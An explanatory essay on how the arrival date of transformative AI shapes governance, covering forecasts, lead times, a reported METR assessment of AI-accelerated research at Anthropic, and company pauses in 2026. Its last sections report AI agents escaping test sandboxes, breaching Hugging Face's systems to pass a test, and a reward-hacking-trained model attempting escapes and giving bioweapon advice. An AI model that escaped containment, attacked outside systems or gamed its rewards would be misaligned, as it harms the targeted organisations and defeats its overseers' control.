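# Why the arrival date of transformative AI matters for governance

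## How an arrival date limits what can be done

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence capable enough to change civilisation as deeply as the industrial revolution did. Forecasters disagree by decades about when it will arrive. AI governance aims to keep such systems safe and answerable to people through laws, company rules, outside inspections and international agreements, all of which take time to set up. A company can halt a training run (the long computation that produces a new AI model) in a day, but a law or a system of international inspection takes years. The arrival date therefore limits which safeguards can be in place by then. It also affects who will be in charge of them and which will already have stopped working.

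A *timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone, and careful researchers express it as probabilities spread over many years. Some people in AI policy plan for arrival within a year or two and want measures that can start immediately. Others expect it to take decades and worry that rushed rules will be clumsy. Still others think sound policy should not depend on a date. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, lists timelines among the field's "strategic parameters", the facts about the world that determine which interventions are necessary, viable or useful.

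### Arrival of what?

An arrival date can be given only for a defined milestone. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a RAND report that language models largely drafted and its authors checked. It describes wargames from 2024 in which the players' policy recommendations varied dramatically depending on how the players defined artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI at human level across most kinds of work) and how much time they believed they had.

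One common milestone is automated AI research, in which AI systems do some or all of the work of designing and training their successors. The AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), divides this into steps. An "automated coder" can replace the whole coding staff of an AI project. A "superhuman AI researcher" also matches the best human researchers in research taste, the judgement used to choose experiments and learn from them, and so makes every human AI researcher obsolete. Either could first be developed inside a single company without anyone outside noticing that day.

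Superintelligence is a higher bar, meaning AI that is far better than the best people at nearly every intellectual task. The AI Futures Project defines "far better" as a lead over the best humans that is twice as large as their lead over the median professional.

Economists tend to date the arrival of transformative AI by its visible effect on productivity, jobs and growth. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three dates: when a capability first exists, probably within the company that built it; when it is deployed in widely used products; and when change across society begins. The gaps can be long. American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on work until 2045 may both be right. They also warn against relying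 on the electrical precedent, since software spreads through the cloud almost instantly and a capable enough AI system might help with its own deployment.

The wording of a question alone can change the forecast arrival date by almost 70 years. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median date was 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

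The most important milestone for planning safeguards is the point after which people can no longer change course. By then, AI systems might have taken control, a small group might hold power through them, or people might have handed over too many decisions to take them back. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord sets a threshold for transformative AI with planning in mind. AI meets this threshold when it could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend), has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the world's rate of technological progress. He expects plans that mature after such a point to be seriously disrupted.

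A safeguard depends on people who can still act on it. An inspector's finding matters if a regulator can order a shutdown, and the order matters if the company still controls the model. Even a flawless law does nothing if it takes effect when nobody can carry out such an order any longer. Even if people keep control but the world changes a great deal, the agencies, firms and voters that a plan relied on may no longer exist in the same form.

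This is usually true, but not always. A post on the blog Multiplier argues that the useful answer to "timelines to what?" is "when the most important decisions will get made", and that those decisions are spread over years on either side of any technical milestone. The post cites AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of a 50% chance of fully automated AI research by March 2031. Yet in conversation, Greenblatt agreed to a rough estimate that decisions made after 2036 account for about 40% of the importance of all future decisions. If people are still in charge after the dangerous period, they will have much left to decide about how to use what they have built. Slow work will be useful then, but safeguards against losing control have to come first.

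The milestones could also come in different orders. AI could improve so fast within a laboratory that the point of no return passes before the economy visibly changes, or the economy could change for years beforehand. A security agency and a labour ministry may therefore need different dates. Sarma and colleagues propose tying security measures to demonstrated capabilities, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous once it exists, even if nobody sells it. Governments can wait for wages and employment to change before paying benefits, but the systems for paying them need years of legislative and administrative work.

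### Lead time, policy window, feasibility deadline

*Lead time* is the time between deciding to adopt a safeguard and having it work. Passports also have a lead time, so a traveller who applies for one today cannot fly today, however urgent the trip. Laws have a long lead time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment, notes that AI capabilities improve markedly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement.

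Some delay comes before the decision. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), a paper about AI that controls robots, proposes measuring three lags: observational lag by the delay in reporting, institutional lag by the time institutions take to respond, and distributive lag by the time it takes to adjust who gains and who loses. The paper is a forward-looking argument with little direct evidence behind it yet, but the division is useful. A government that learns of a problem a year late starts work on its law a year late, and drafting the law faster does not recover that year.

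A *policy window*, a term from the political scientist John Kingdon, is a limited period in which political attention makes it possible to adopt a measure. For example, parents may ask a town council for a pedestrian crossing for ten years without success. If a car then hits a child, the council may approve the money within weeks, but it will spend the money elsewhere if the parents have no plan ready by the autumn. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) draws the same lesson from the early internet and warns that the opportunity to set up effective AI rules may not last. It also notes that when there were no dedicated rules for the internet, oversight fell largely to the courts, which applied existing criminal, contract and tort law. Some oversight therefore remains after a missed window, but under laws that were not designed for the new technology.

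A *feasibility deadline* is the point after which a measure no longer works, even if everyone wants it. In AI, the standard candidate for a measure with such a deadline is the compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. Developers can now also improve results by using more computation when a model answers, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that this may weaken thresholds that count only training computation.

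Public attention often follows an accident, so the political opportunity to act may come only after the easiest remedy has stopped working. This is part of Ord's case against waiting for uncertainty about the arrival date to clear. He thinks the uncertainty will probably last until events are upon us, when governments will have time for little beyond knee-jerk responses.

### The readiness condition

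Call the date on which work on a safeguard starts *s*, its lead time *L*, and the date of arrival *T*. The safeguard is ready in time only if

*T* > *s* + *L*.

Nobody knows *T*, so we can only estimate the probability that a safeguard will be ready in time. If a forecaster gives arrival by date *t* a probability of *F*(*t*), that probability is 1 − *F*(*s* + *L*).

In an invented example, Forecaster A gives a 40% chance of arrival by the end of 2027, 55% by the end of 2028, 65% by the end of 2029 and 85% by the end of 2034. Forecaster B gives 5%, 8%, 12% and 30% for the same dates. Both use "arrival" to mean the point after which people can no longer change course. Work on three measures begins in January 2027.

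| Lead time | Ready at the end of | Chance of being in time, A | Chance of being in time, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 2027 | 60% | 95% |
| Three years | 2029 | 35% | 88% |
| Eight years | 2034 | 15% | 70% |

For A, the eight-year measure is unlikely to be finished in time, and even the one-year measure has a two-in-five chance of being late. B can reasonably start all three.

If the one-year measure starts a year late, in January 2028, A's chance of having it in time drops from 60% to 45%, and B's from 95% to 92%. Each drop, 15 points for A and 3 for B, is the probability that the forecaster puts on transformative AI arriving in the extra year. B may well accept the lower chance in exchange for another year of evidence and a better design. Sarma and colleagues name several drawbacks of acting in haste: compliance burdens that favour large incumbents over start-ups, rules that hinder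 defensive uses of AI, and lost research that goes uncounted because nobody pursues it. They recommend starting early on what is useful whenever transformative AI arrives, such as building technical expertise in government and the capacity to evaluate AI systems.

The forecasters are closer on slower measures than the table suggests. Between the end of 2029 and the end of 2034, A puts 20 points of probability and B puts 18. If each spreads them evenly, a year's delay to the three-year measure costs A 4 points and B 3.6. Two people who disagree sharply about when AI will arrive can thus agree fairly closely on what it costs to dawdle over a law. (A has less to lose, of course: 4 points out of 35, against B's 3.6 out of 88.)

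Ord applies the same calculation to his own career. A book takes about five years to go from first plan to influence, and he thinks there is about a one-in-five chance that transformative AI will arrive in that time, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. He used to think there was no time for another book, but now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

If a measure has a feasibility deadline *D*, after which it stops working, it is useful at arrival only if *T* falls between *s* + *L* and *D*. Suppose the one-year measure in the example expires at the end of 2034. A then gives a 45% probability (85 minus 40) that AI arrives while the measure works. B gives only 25% (30 minus 5), because B thinks AI will most likely arrive after the measure has expired. B therefore has much worse odds than A with this measure, despite having much better odds with one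 that lasts.

Being ready in time also does not guarantee that a safeguard works, and a late safeguard may still address part of the problem. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) considers the case where AI changes repeatedly and each change calls for a response. It describes a mismatch, τ_capability < τ_response, meaning that consequential changes to deployed systems come at shorter intervals than the time needed to assess them and respond adequately. According to the paper, this inequality alone does not prove that safeguards fail, because existing restrictions may already cover a change and a developer can hold back a release until the response is ready. The option to delay also matters for the readiness condition, which treats *T* as outside anyone's control. A pause in development, or a deliberate limit on how fast the most capable systems improve, would make *T* later and give every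 slower measure a better chance.

### Three ways in which the date matters

The arrival date of transformative AI limits what can be done in three ways. Most obviously, it sets how much time is left, which the readiness condition covers. It also determines who leads and governs when the technology arrives, and which measures still work then.

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, sketches the world at three possible dates for the full automation of AI research. If it happens by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies very probably gets there first. In that scenario, governments have made limited use of AI, the US government has made no major investment in safety research, and no binding international agreement on transformative AI exists. By 2035 the United States probably still leads, but China has a substantial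 chance, especially if it can make its own advanced chips, and other American firms or a government project may have overtaken today's companies. By 2045 the two countries are about equally likely to lead. These sketches are rough, as the paper acknowledges, and nobody can check a picture of 2045. Still, it seems hard to dispute the paper's modest central point that a safeguard relying on the promises of particular American companies is worth more if automation comes early than if it comes late.

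Ord illustrates how much can change before a late arrival date. Large language models did not exist nine years before he wrote. By 2035, nine years after, the United States will be in the presidential term after next, a burst bubble may have removed today's leaders, and double-digit unemployment could have changed what voters will accept. He therefore advises anyone who takes late dates seriously to be less keen on plans tailored to today's world, less ready to compromise their values to please whoever now runs companies and governments, and more careful about claims that will look discredited if the years pass uneventfully.

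A later arrival date can weaken some governance measures and make others possible. Ord's example of a measure that can backfire is American controls on chip exports to China. They hold China back if transformative AI arrives early, but by 2035 they may have given it thirteen years of incentive to build its own chip industry. The chance to set technical standards can also pass, since *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* expects early design choices and security protocols to shape what governance can do once AI systems are integrated with infrastructure and with one another. Other proposals that no legislature would pass today may become politically ordinary after a decade of living with AI. Forethought also expects institutions with that experience to be better at adopting new systems, perhaps including tools that improve their own decisions.

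### Timeline and takeoff

*Takeoff* is the period between AI that can automate AI research and superintelligence. A timeline covers the period before takeoff starts, and takeoff speed describes how long takeoff lasts. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, uses the same dividing line in its note *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which forecasts only the timeline. Sarma and colleagues describe two other usages. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, and calls takeoff "fast" if it lasts minutes to days. The researcher Paul Christiano calls takeoff "slow" if economic output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even this slow takeoff would bring faster growth than any on record.

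An early date and a fast takeoff tend to go together, and Forethought gives two reasons. First, AI can speed up its own improvement through better software, better chip designs and the building of more chips, and it is likely to automate the faster of these loops earlier. New software can run on existing machines, while a new chip factory takes years to build, so an early takeoff would rely mostly on software and would be fast. Second, the date and the speed both depend on how hard it is to improve AI. If each step up in capability is hard and expensive, AI takes longer both to reach the level of a human researcher and to improve beyond it.

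Takeoff speed tends to vary with the arrival date, but a fast or slow takeoff could follow either an early or a late arrival. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, takeoff sometimes lasts months and sometimes stalls until developers add more computing power. Much depends on whether the AI gets better at finding good research ideas faster than those ideas become harder to find, which the arrival date of the automated coder does not determine. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the automated coder within a year and a 60% chance that it would follow within three. Sarma and colleagues also describe a camp that expects a decade or more between fully automated research and superintelligence, because limits in hardware, data or theory will slow progress. A late takeoff could also be sudden. If the missing ingredient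 is an idea, and somebody finds it in 2045, developers could apply it at once to two more decades' worth of chips.

The time available to put a safeguard in place is the time until automated AI research arrives plus the length of the takeoff that follows. Suppose that automated AI research arrives in July 2028 and that superintelligence marks the point of no return. The three-year measure from the example is ready at the end of 2029. If takeoff lasts six months, the measure comes a year too late. If takeoff lasts three years, the measure has been in force for eighteen months when superintelligence arrives, and officials have had that time to find its faults, perhaps with the help of AI systems that people still control.

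## The November 2026 report on Anthropic and the plans it changed

On 5 November 2026, METR reported that AI was probably already speeding up AI research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Within weeks, several forecasters had moved their forecasts two or three years earlier. One of them concluded that most non-technical people in AI safety were working on things that would come too late.

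### What METR measured

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on 11 weeks of access to the company, from 12 August to 29 October. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, published long extracts describing what METR's researchers saw. Anthropic gave the researchers test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, records of its spending on AI agents, staff surveys and documents on research that AI had done by itself. They also held about 15 interviews with key staff, on agreed topics that excluded the most sensitive ones.

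The report's main figure comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines the results of many standard tests. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so one year now brings nearly two years' worth of progress at the old pace. METR also used the interviews and other data to make a looser overall judgement that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The researchers would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

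Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7 in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, whose training ended between July and October. Mowshowitz concedes that, from the released models alone, one can argue that progress jumped once, with the model Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The scores that count against this view come from the unreleased models, which the public cannot test.

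METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Luisa Rodriguez says that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it in late 2025 but cannot explain why it has lasted. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then does the same.) METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration.

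That 80% is a share of the extra speed, not of all progress. If the old rate is 1, the new one is 1.9. On the simplest reading, AI supplies 0.72 of the additional 0.9, and without AI Anthropic would be advancing at 1.18 times its old rate. AI would then be multiplying the pace by about 1.6 (1.9 ÷ 1.18). At the top of the confidence interval, 2.8, the same calculation gives slightly more than 2. On the central figures, then, AI alone has not quite doubled the pace, although a doubling is well within the uncertainty.

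Anthropic's staff report far larger effects on their own work. In informal polls, users of its most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considers this very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and individual output doesn't measure the company's rate of progress. *My picture of the present in AI*, which predates the report, illustrates how much smaller the overall gain can be, estimating that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of the work, researchers also need computing power for experiments, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80% of progress, with more training compute and data supplying the rest.

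Anthropic does not yet have a superhuman AI researcher. Its staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger part.

### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Publishing everything might not settle the matter, since much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations are unsure how to combine it.

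Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the cuts in a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that explaining what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster and worsen the risks that concern METR. He also called the information commercially sensitive. Outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research.

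METR's independence has limits too. It takes no money from AI companies, but it can do this kind of work only if they give it access. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that one co-author received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project, and that METR has acknowledged strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies. There is little sign that these ties made METR lenient. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that the public risk report Anthropic had issued in August "overall understates" the acceleration. However, Anthropic may not mind a finding that its research has doubled in speed, because it is preparing to list its shares.

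METR lists reasons its estimate may be wrong in either direction. It may be too high because factors other than AI contributed, because the index favours tasks with answers that are easy to verify, and because Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast. It may be too low because some growth rates have risen again recently, because AI is taking over more research tasks, and because the index has sometimes lagged behind real-world effects. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months, but it is not confident in that conclusion, and its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work.

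OpenAI later published a study of its own research with richer public data. On a measure similar to METR's, OpenAI found only a small increase in the rate of progress, Mother Jones reports, even though many of its employees use tens of thousands of dollars' worth of AI a day. This is evidence against the idea that today's best AI doubles the pace wherever researchers use it heavily. Some of Anthropic's doubling could be recovery from a slow start. The OpenAI study is weaker evidence against early arrival dates, because the date depends on the first company to get there.

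The exact figure matters to Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which capabilities improve. Rodriguez explains that by then the company plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. In August, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached that point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

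McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against the policy. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had determined it had met the policy's threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, in its technical document for the new Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had placed that model below the threshold, with some uncertainty. Nicholas Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both can be true, since one statement is about a single model and the other about where the research is heading. Acting on the expectation makes sense when security work has a long lead time, because a company that waits until it has observed the doubling will still be doing that work afterwards.

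### How far the forecasts moved

The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much earlier. Eli Lifland's median date for a superhuman AI researcher went from about 2030 to 2027. All the project's forecasters now think such an AI is likely to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. On the same assumption, they give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. According to another post by Mowshowitz, they name METR's report as the biggest single influence on the update.

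In April the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, put his median date for superintelligence at 2030 and the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 at 25%, according to *Reflections on AI Timelines* (2026) on the blog valuelockedin. He now expects an "intelligence explosion", very rapid improvement driven by AI itself, in 2027. If METR is right, AI's contribution to progress is five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, the scenario that made the project famous.

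One report can move the expected date by years because the date depends heavily on the pace of progress. Suppose a milestone is four years away at the old pace. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times that pace would put it between sixteen months and just over three years away, even if the pace never changed again. If the pace is now double and doubles once more after a year, the milestone arrives in eighteen months. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year.

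The word "naively" matters, because the extrapolation assumes that each gain in capability keeps making the next one come faster. Mother Jones reports that skeptics of a runaway acceleration point out that recent gains came with huge increases in money and computing power, which may not continue. They add that better AI researchers might not be enough to set off runaway growth. METR's finding of no bottleneck is relevant to these doubts, but Anthropic removed the analysis behind it.

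Mowshowitz thinks some of the movement corrects an earlier mistake. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, and he asks why people needed METR to believe it. His own probability for a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is below 50%, "but not so far under". He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, warned in a series of talks that very rapid progress could come soon.

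Larger groups of forecasters have given much later dates, but before the report and mostly for different milestones. They include the expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), users of the forecasting site Metaculus, and respondents to a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, run by the research group AI Impacts.

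| Forecaster | Milestone | Median date | Forecast made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | Superhuman AI researcher | about 2030 | before the report |
| Lifland | Superhuman AI researcher, no deliberate slowdown | 2027 | November 2026 |
| Kokotajlo | Superintelligence | 2030 | April 2026 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 | July 2026 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | October 2032 | July 2026 |
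| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 | April–May 2026 |
| AI Impacts survey | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 | 2023 |

The definitions explain part of the gap. The stricter Metaculus question requires, among other things, a system that can direct a robot to assemble a model car, which a superhuman AI researcher need not be able to do. The institute's experts were predicting when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which may be well after a company has built it. Their 2050 estimate also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert put the chance of that at 80%, so the overall chance by 2050 is only about 40%. Even after accounting for these differences, the panel and the AI Futures Project clearly disagree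 about how fast AI will improve.

The condition "no deliberate slowdown" also affects forecasts. The AI safety researcher Nikola Jurkovic expected AGI by the end of 2027. But when readers questioned him about his *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* (December 2024), he gave a median of mid-2029 for superintelligence, largely because treaties, pauses, sabotage or war might intervene. Someone deciding whether to campaign for a pause needs the forecast without a slowdown, because it describes what the pause would prevent. The overall forecast, which includes the chance that others will slow things down first, is the one to use when judging whether a law will be ready in time.

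### From a date to a plan

Jurkovic's *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (2026) gives advice based on the new dates. He puts the median date for superintelligence, absent a slowdown, at perhaps early 2028, and he expects AI to automate and accelerate much of AI research during 2027. The leading company may not solve alignment in that time. In a substantial share of the futures where it doesn't, he argues, avoiding catastrophe requires a pause or aggressive pacing within the next 6 to 12 months. Pacing means deliberately slowing AI improvement, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for in September.

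Most non-technical people in AI safety, Jurkovic thinks, are working on plans that are unlikely to pay off in that time. He would have them do one of three things:

- persuade the AI companies to slow down without waiting for governments
- lobby California for a law or an executive order that imposes a slowdown
- lobby Congress or the Trump administration, if an incident about ten times as severe as July's attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, happens within six months

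Technical researchers outside the companies should develop the measurements that a pause would need and look for evidence of danger from inside the companies.

His starting date has moved twice. In December 2024 his median for AGI, which he defines as AI able to do 95% of the remote work that existed in 2022, was the end of 2027. In February 2026 he added a note changing it to the end of 2029, because his predictions for 2025 had been somewhat too high and progress had affected the real world less than he expected. In November he returned to the end of 2027, mainly because of METR's report. The report's public case depends heavily on scores, even though he had chosen the later date when high scores turned out to matter less than he had thought. The evidence that Anthropic removed may justify the return to 2027, but his readers cannot check it.

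To set a deadline in 2027, Jurkovic has to assume that people may lose the ability to change course before superintelligence arrives, while AI is taking over the research. This is plausible, but it does not follow from a median date of early 2028 for superintelligence. If superintelligence itself is the point of no return, a safeguard ready by early 2028 still has about an even chance of being in time. The deadline also applies only to futures where alignment fails and a slowdown could still help. Slower work keeps its value in other futures. Jurkovic can reply that the futures his deadline covers are the ones where most is at stake, and that too few people are working on them. His advice would then be sound for the next person choosing a project, but not for everyone at once.

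Companies are the natural first choice because they can act quickly. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. That is some evidence that companies will slow down without a law, although nobody has shown that outside campaigning caused the delay. Six weeks is also far from an aggressive slowdown. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can confirm the new one. A rival has little reason to match a delay it cannot verify, which is a good argument for the measurements Jurkovic wants technical researchers to develop. But his new plan asks a great deal of outsiders without money, standing or other kinds of capital, and in 2024 he thought such people would have little influence over what happened.

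Under California's constitution, an ordinary law passed in 2027 takes effect on 1 January 2028, some weeks after Jurkovic's 12 months run out. It can take effect at once only if two thirds of each house vote to treat it as urgent. Companies might start to comply as soon as the governor signs, so a law could still work in time, but there would be no time for a second attempt if the first failed. The governor could issue an executive order much sooner, but governors mostly direct state agencies, and an order that stopped private companies from training models would probably face an immediate challenge in court.

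Jurkovic is right to make lobbying in Washington depend on an incident. President Trump has disagreed with calls for a slowdown, as The Indian Express reports, and his administration has encouraged companies to police themselves. A severe incident could open a policy window. In 2024 Jurkovic expected strong political will to lock down the AI companies in 2025 or 2026, and he warned that the result would be poor if no plan was ready. A plan drafted now may not be used within his six months, but it will still be useful if the incident comes in 2029.

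Mowshowitz sets a harder test, that a plan should work whether the date is early or late. He rejects any plan that assumes more time than 2027 allows, and any plan that assumes the crucial events happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they take longer. He has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody builds it in 2027, and concludes that people need more time.

Better ways to measure AI progress pass his test, because a regulator can use them in 2027 or in 2035. A promise from Anthropic to slow down may fail it, because another company could be leading by 2035. Dropping all slow work also fails, since it would leave nothing ready if the expected date moved later again, as Jurkovic's did in February. Someone who began a three-year project in December 2024, against his advice at the time to hurry everything, has about a year left. By his current median estimate,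 they have roughly an even chance of finishing before AGI arrives.

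## Pauses, outside evaluators and security work at AI companies

Jurkovic first suggests persuading AI companies to slow down without waiting for governments. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused parts of their work several times, for days or weeks, after their models broke into other organisations' computers. They also began to admit outside evaluators, which took months to arrange, and tightened the security of their models, though reaching the highest standard takes years.

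### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by operating software) could exploit security flaws. The test ran in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep the agents off the internet. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in a server that supplied the sandbox with software packages and escaped through it. On 11 July they entered Hugging Face's internal systems. Fortune (2026) reported that they meant no harm and were only trying to pass the test.

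Hugging Face cut off the attacking agents' access on 13 July. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it did not know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI announced five days later that the agents were its own, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

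OpenAI could have acted earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises a technical report in which the company admitted that its models had already been exploiting flaws and breaking out of test environments, and that it had missed or failed to act on several signs of this. A company can stop a run within a day of deciding to, but OpenAI took weeks to see that it should, so most of the delay was what the paper on governance lag calls observational.

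### What the companies stopped

OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes this step and the longer pauses that followed. Anthropic's models gained access to real computer systems on three occasions during tests in an outside firm's misconfigured environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out the company's response.

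Much of the work the two companies stopped was reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success.

| Company | What it stopped | For how long | What restarted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Advanced models running code or using the internet in research clusters | From July, with each workload reviewed separately | Tighter controls on code and internet access |
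| OpenAI | RL training of its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Hardened research systems and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements |
| Anthropic | Outside cyber tests of unreleased models | Until some time in August | Testers' commitment to rules on isolation and monitoring |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks, and longer for some | A monitor that detects and blocks escape attempts |
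| OpenAI | RL training and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, to 1 October | Software patches, blocked internet access, better monitoring and shutdown |

None of these halted AI development. OpenAI continued smaller-scale training while its largest run waited, and Anthropic kept most of its work going. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, but the delay looks short from outside. A spokesperson told Fortune that the release of Astra, the company's next flagship model, had slipped by "a certain number of weeks".

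The pauses led to lasting changes. OpenAI's new monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the activity appears to breach a critical security boundary, staff then have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to stop the activity. If this works as planned, it shortens the response from weeks to about an hour. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors, and a company under commercial pressure will be tempted to reduce that amount.

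### Who decides when work restarts

OpenAI's written safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, had a rule that applied to Astra. The framework defines a "Critical" level of cyber capability, which a model reaches if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. The framework calls for OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard (Help Net Security, *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold*, 2026).

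On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Some Astra training continued because it already met the stricter requirements, while a significant number of other workloads were put on hold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was at the Critical level and declared its safeguards good enough for release. OpenAI made the judgement at every step of this 25-day process.

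How much the written rule contributed is unclear. OpenAI told reporters in August that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune, and also cited Astra's capabilities. Two weeks later, its spokesperson explained Astra's delay by saying that everything had stopped after Hugging Face. If the attack, rather than the rule, was the real cause, a company with the same rule and no public embarrassment might not have stopped.

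Anthropic provides better evidence that a company will stop work without a scandal. In April, three months before the attack, it froze all changes to its RL environments (sets of tasks with a way of scoring them) for about a month. It had been producing new environments faster than it could check them, and some let a model earn the reward by cheating. During the freeze, the company flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs.

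The company later tested the effects of such faults by deliberately training a model on 80 real environments that models had cheated in or could have. In simulations, the resulting model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other organisations' systems, and it gave advice on building bioweapons when this would earn a good score from the program grading its work. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to that degree. The experiment is good evidence that a month spent repairing environments was worthwhile, but it does not show that the repairs were sufficient. Anthropic suspects that the remaining faults contributed to its incidents.

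OpenAI's August repairs were not enough either. On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained the incident and paused the training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes how the company then set teams of AI agents to attack its defences, which they succeeded in doing in several ways. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives OpenAI's account of how agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet.

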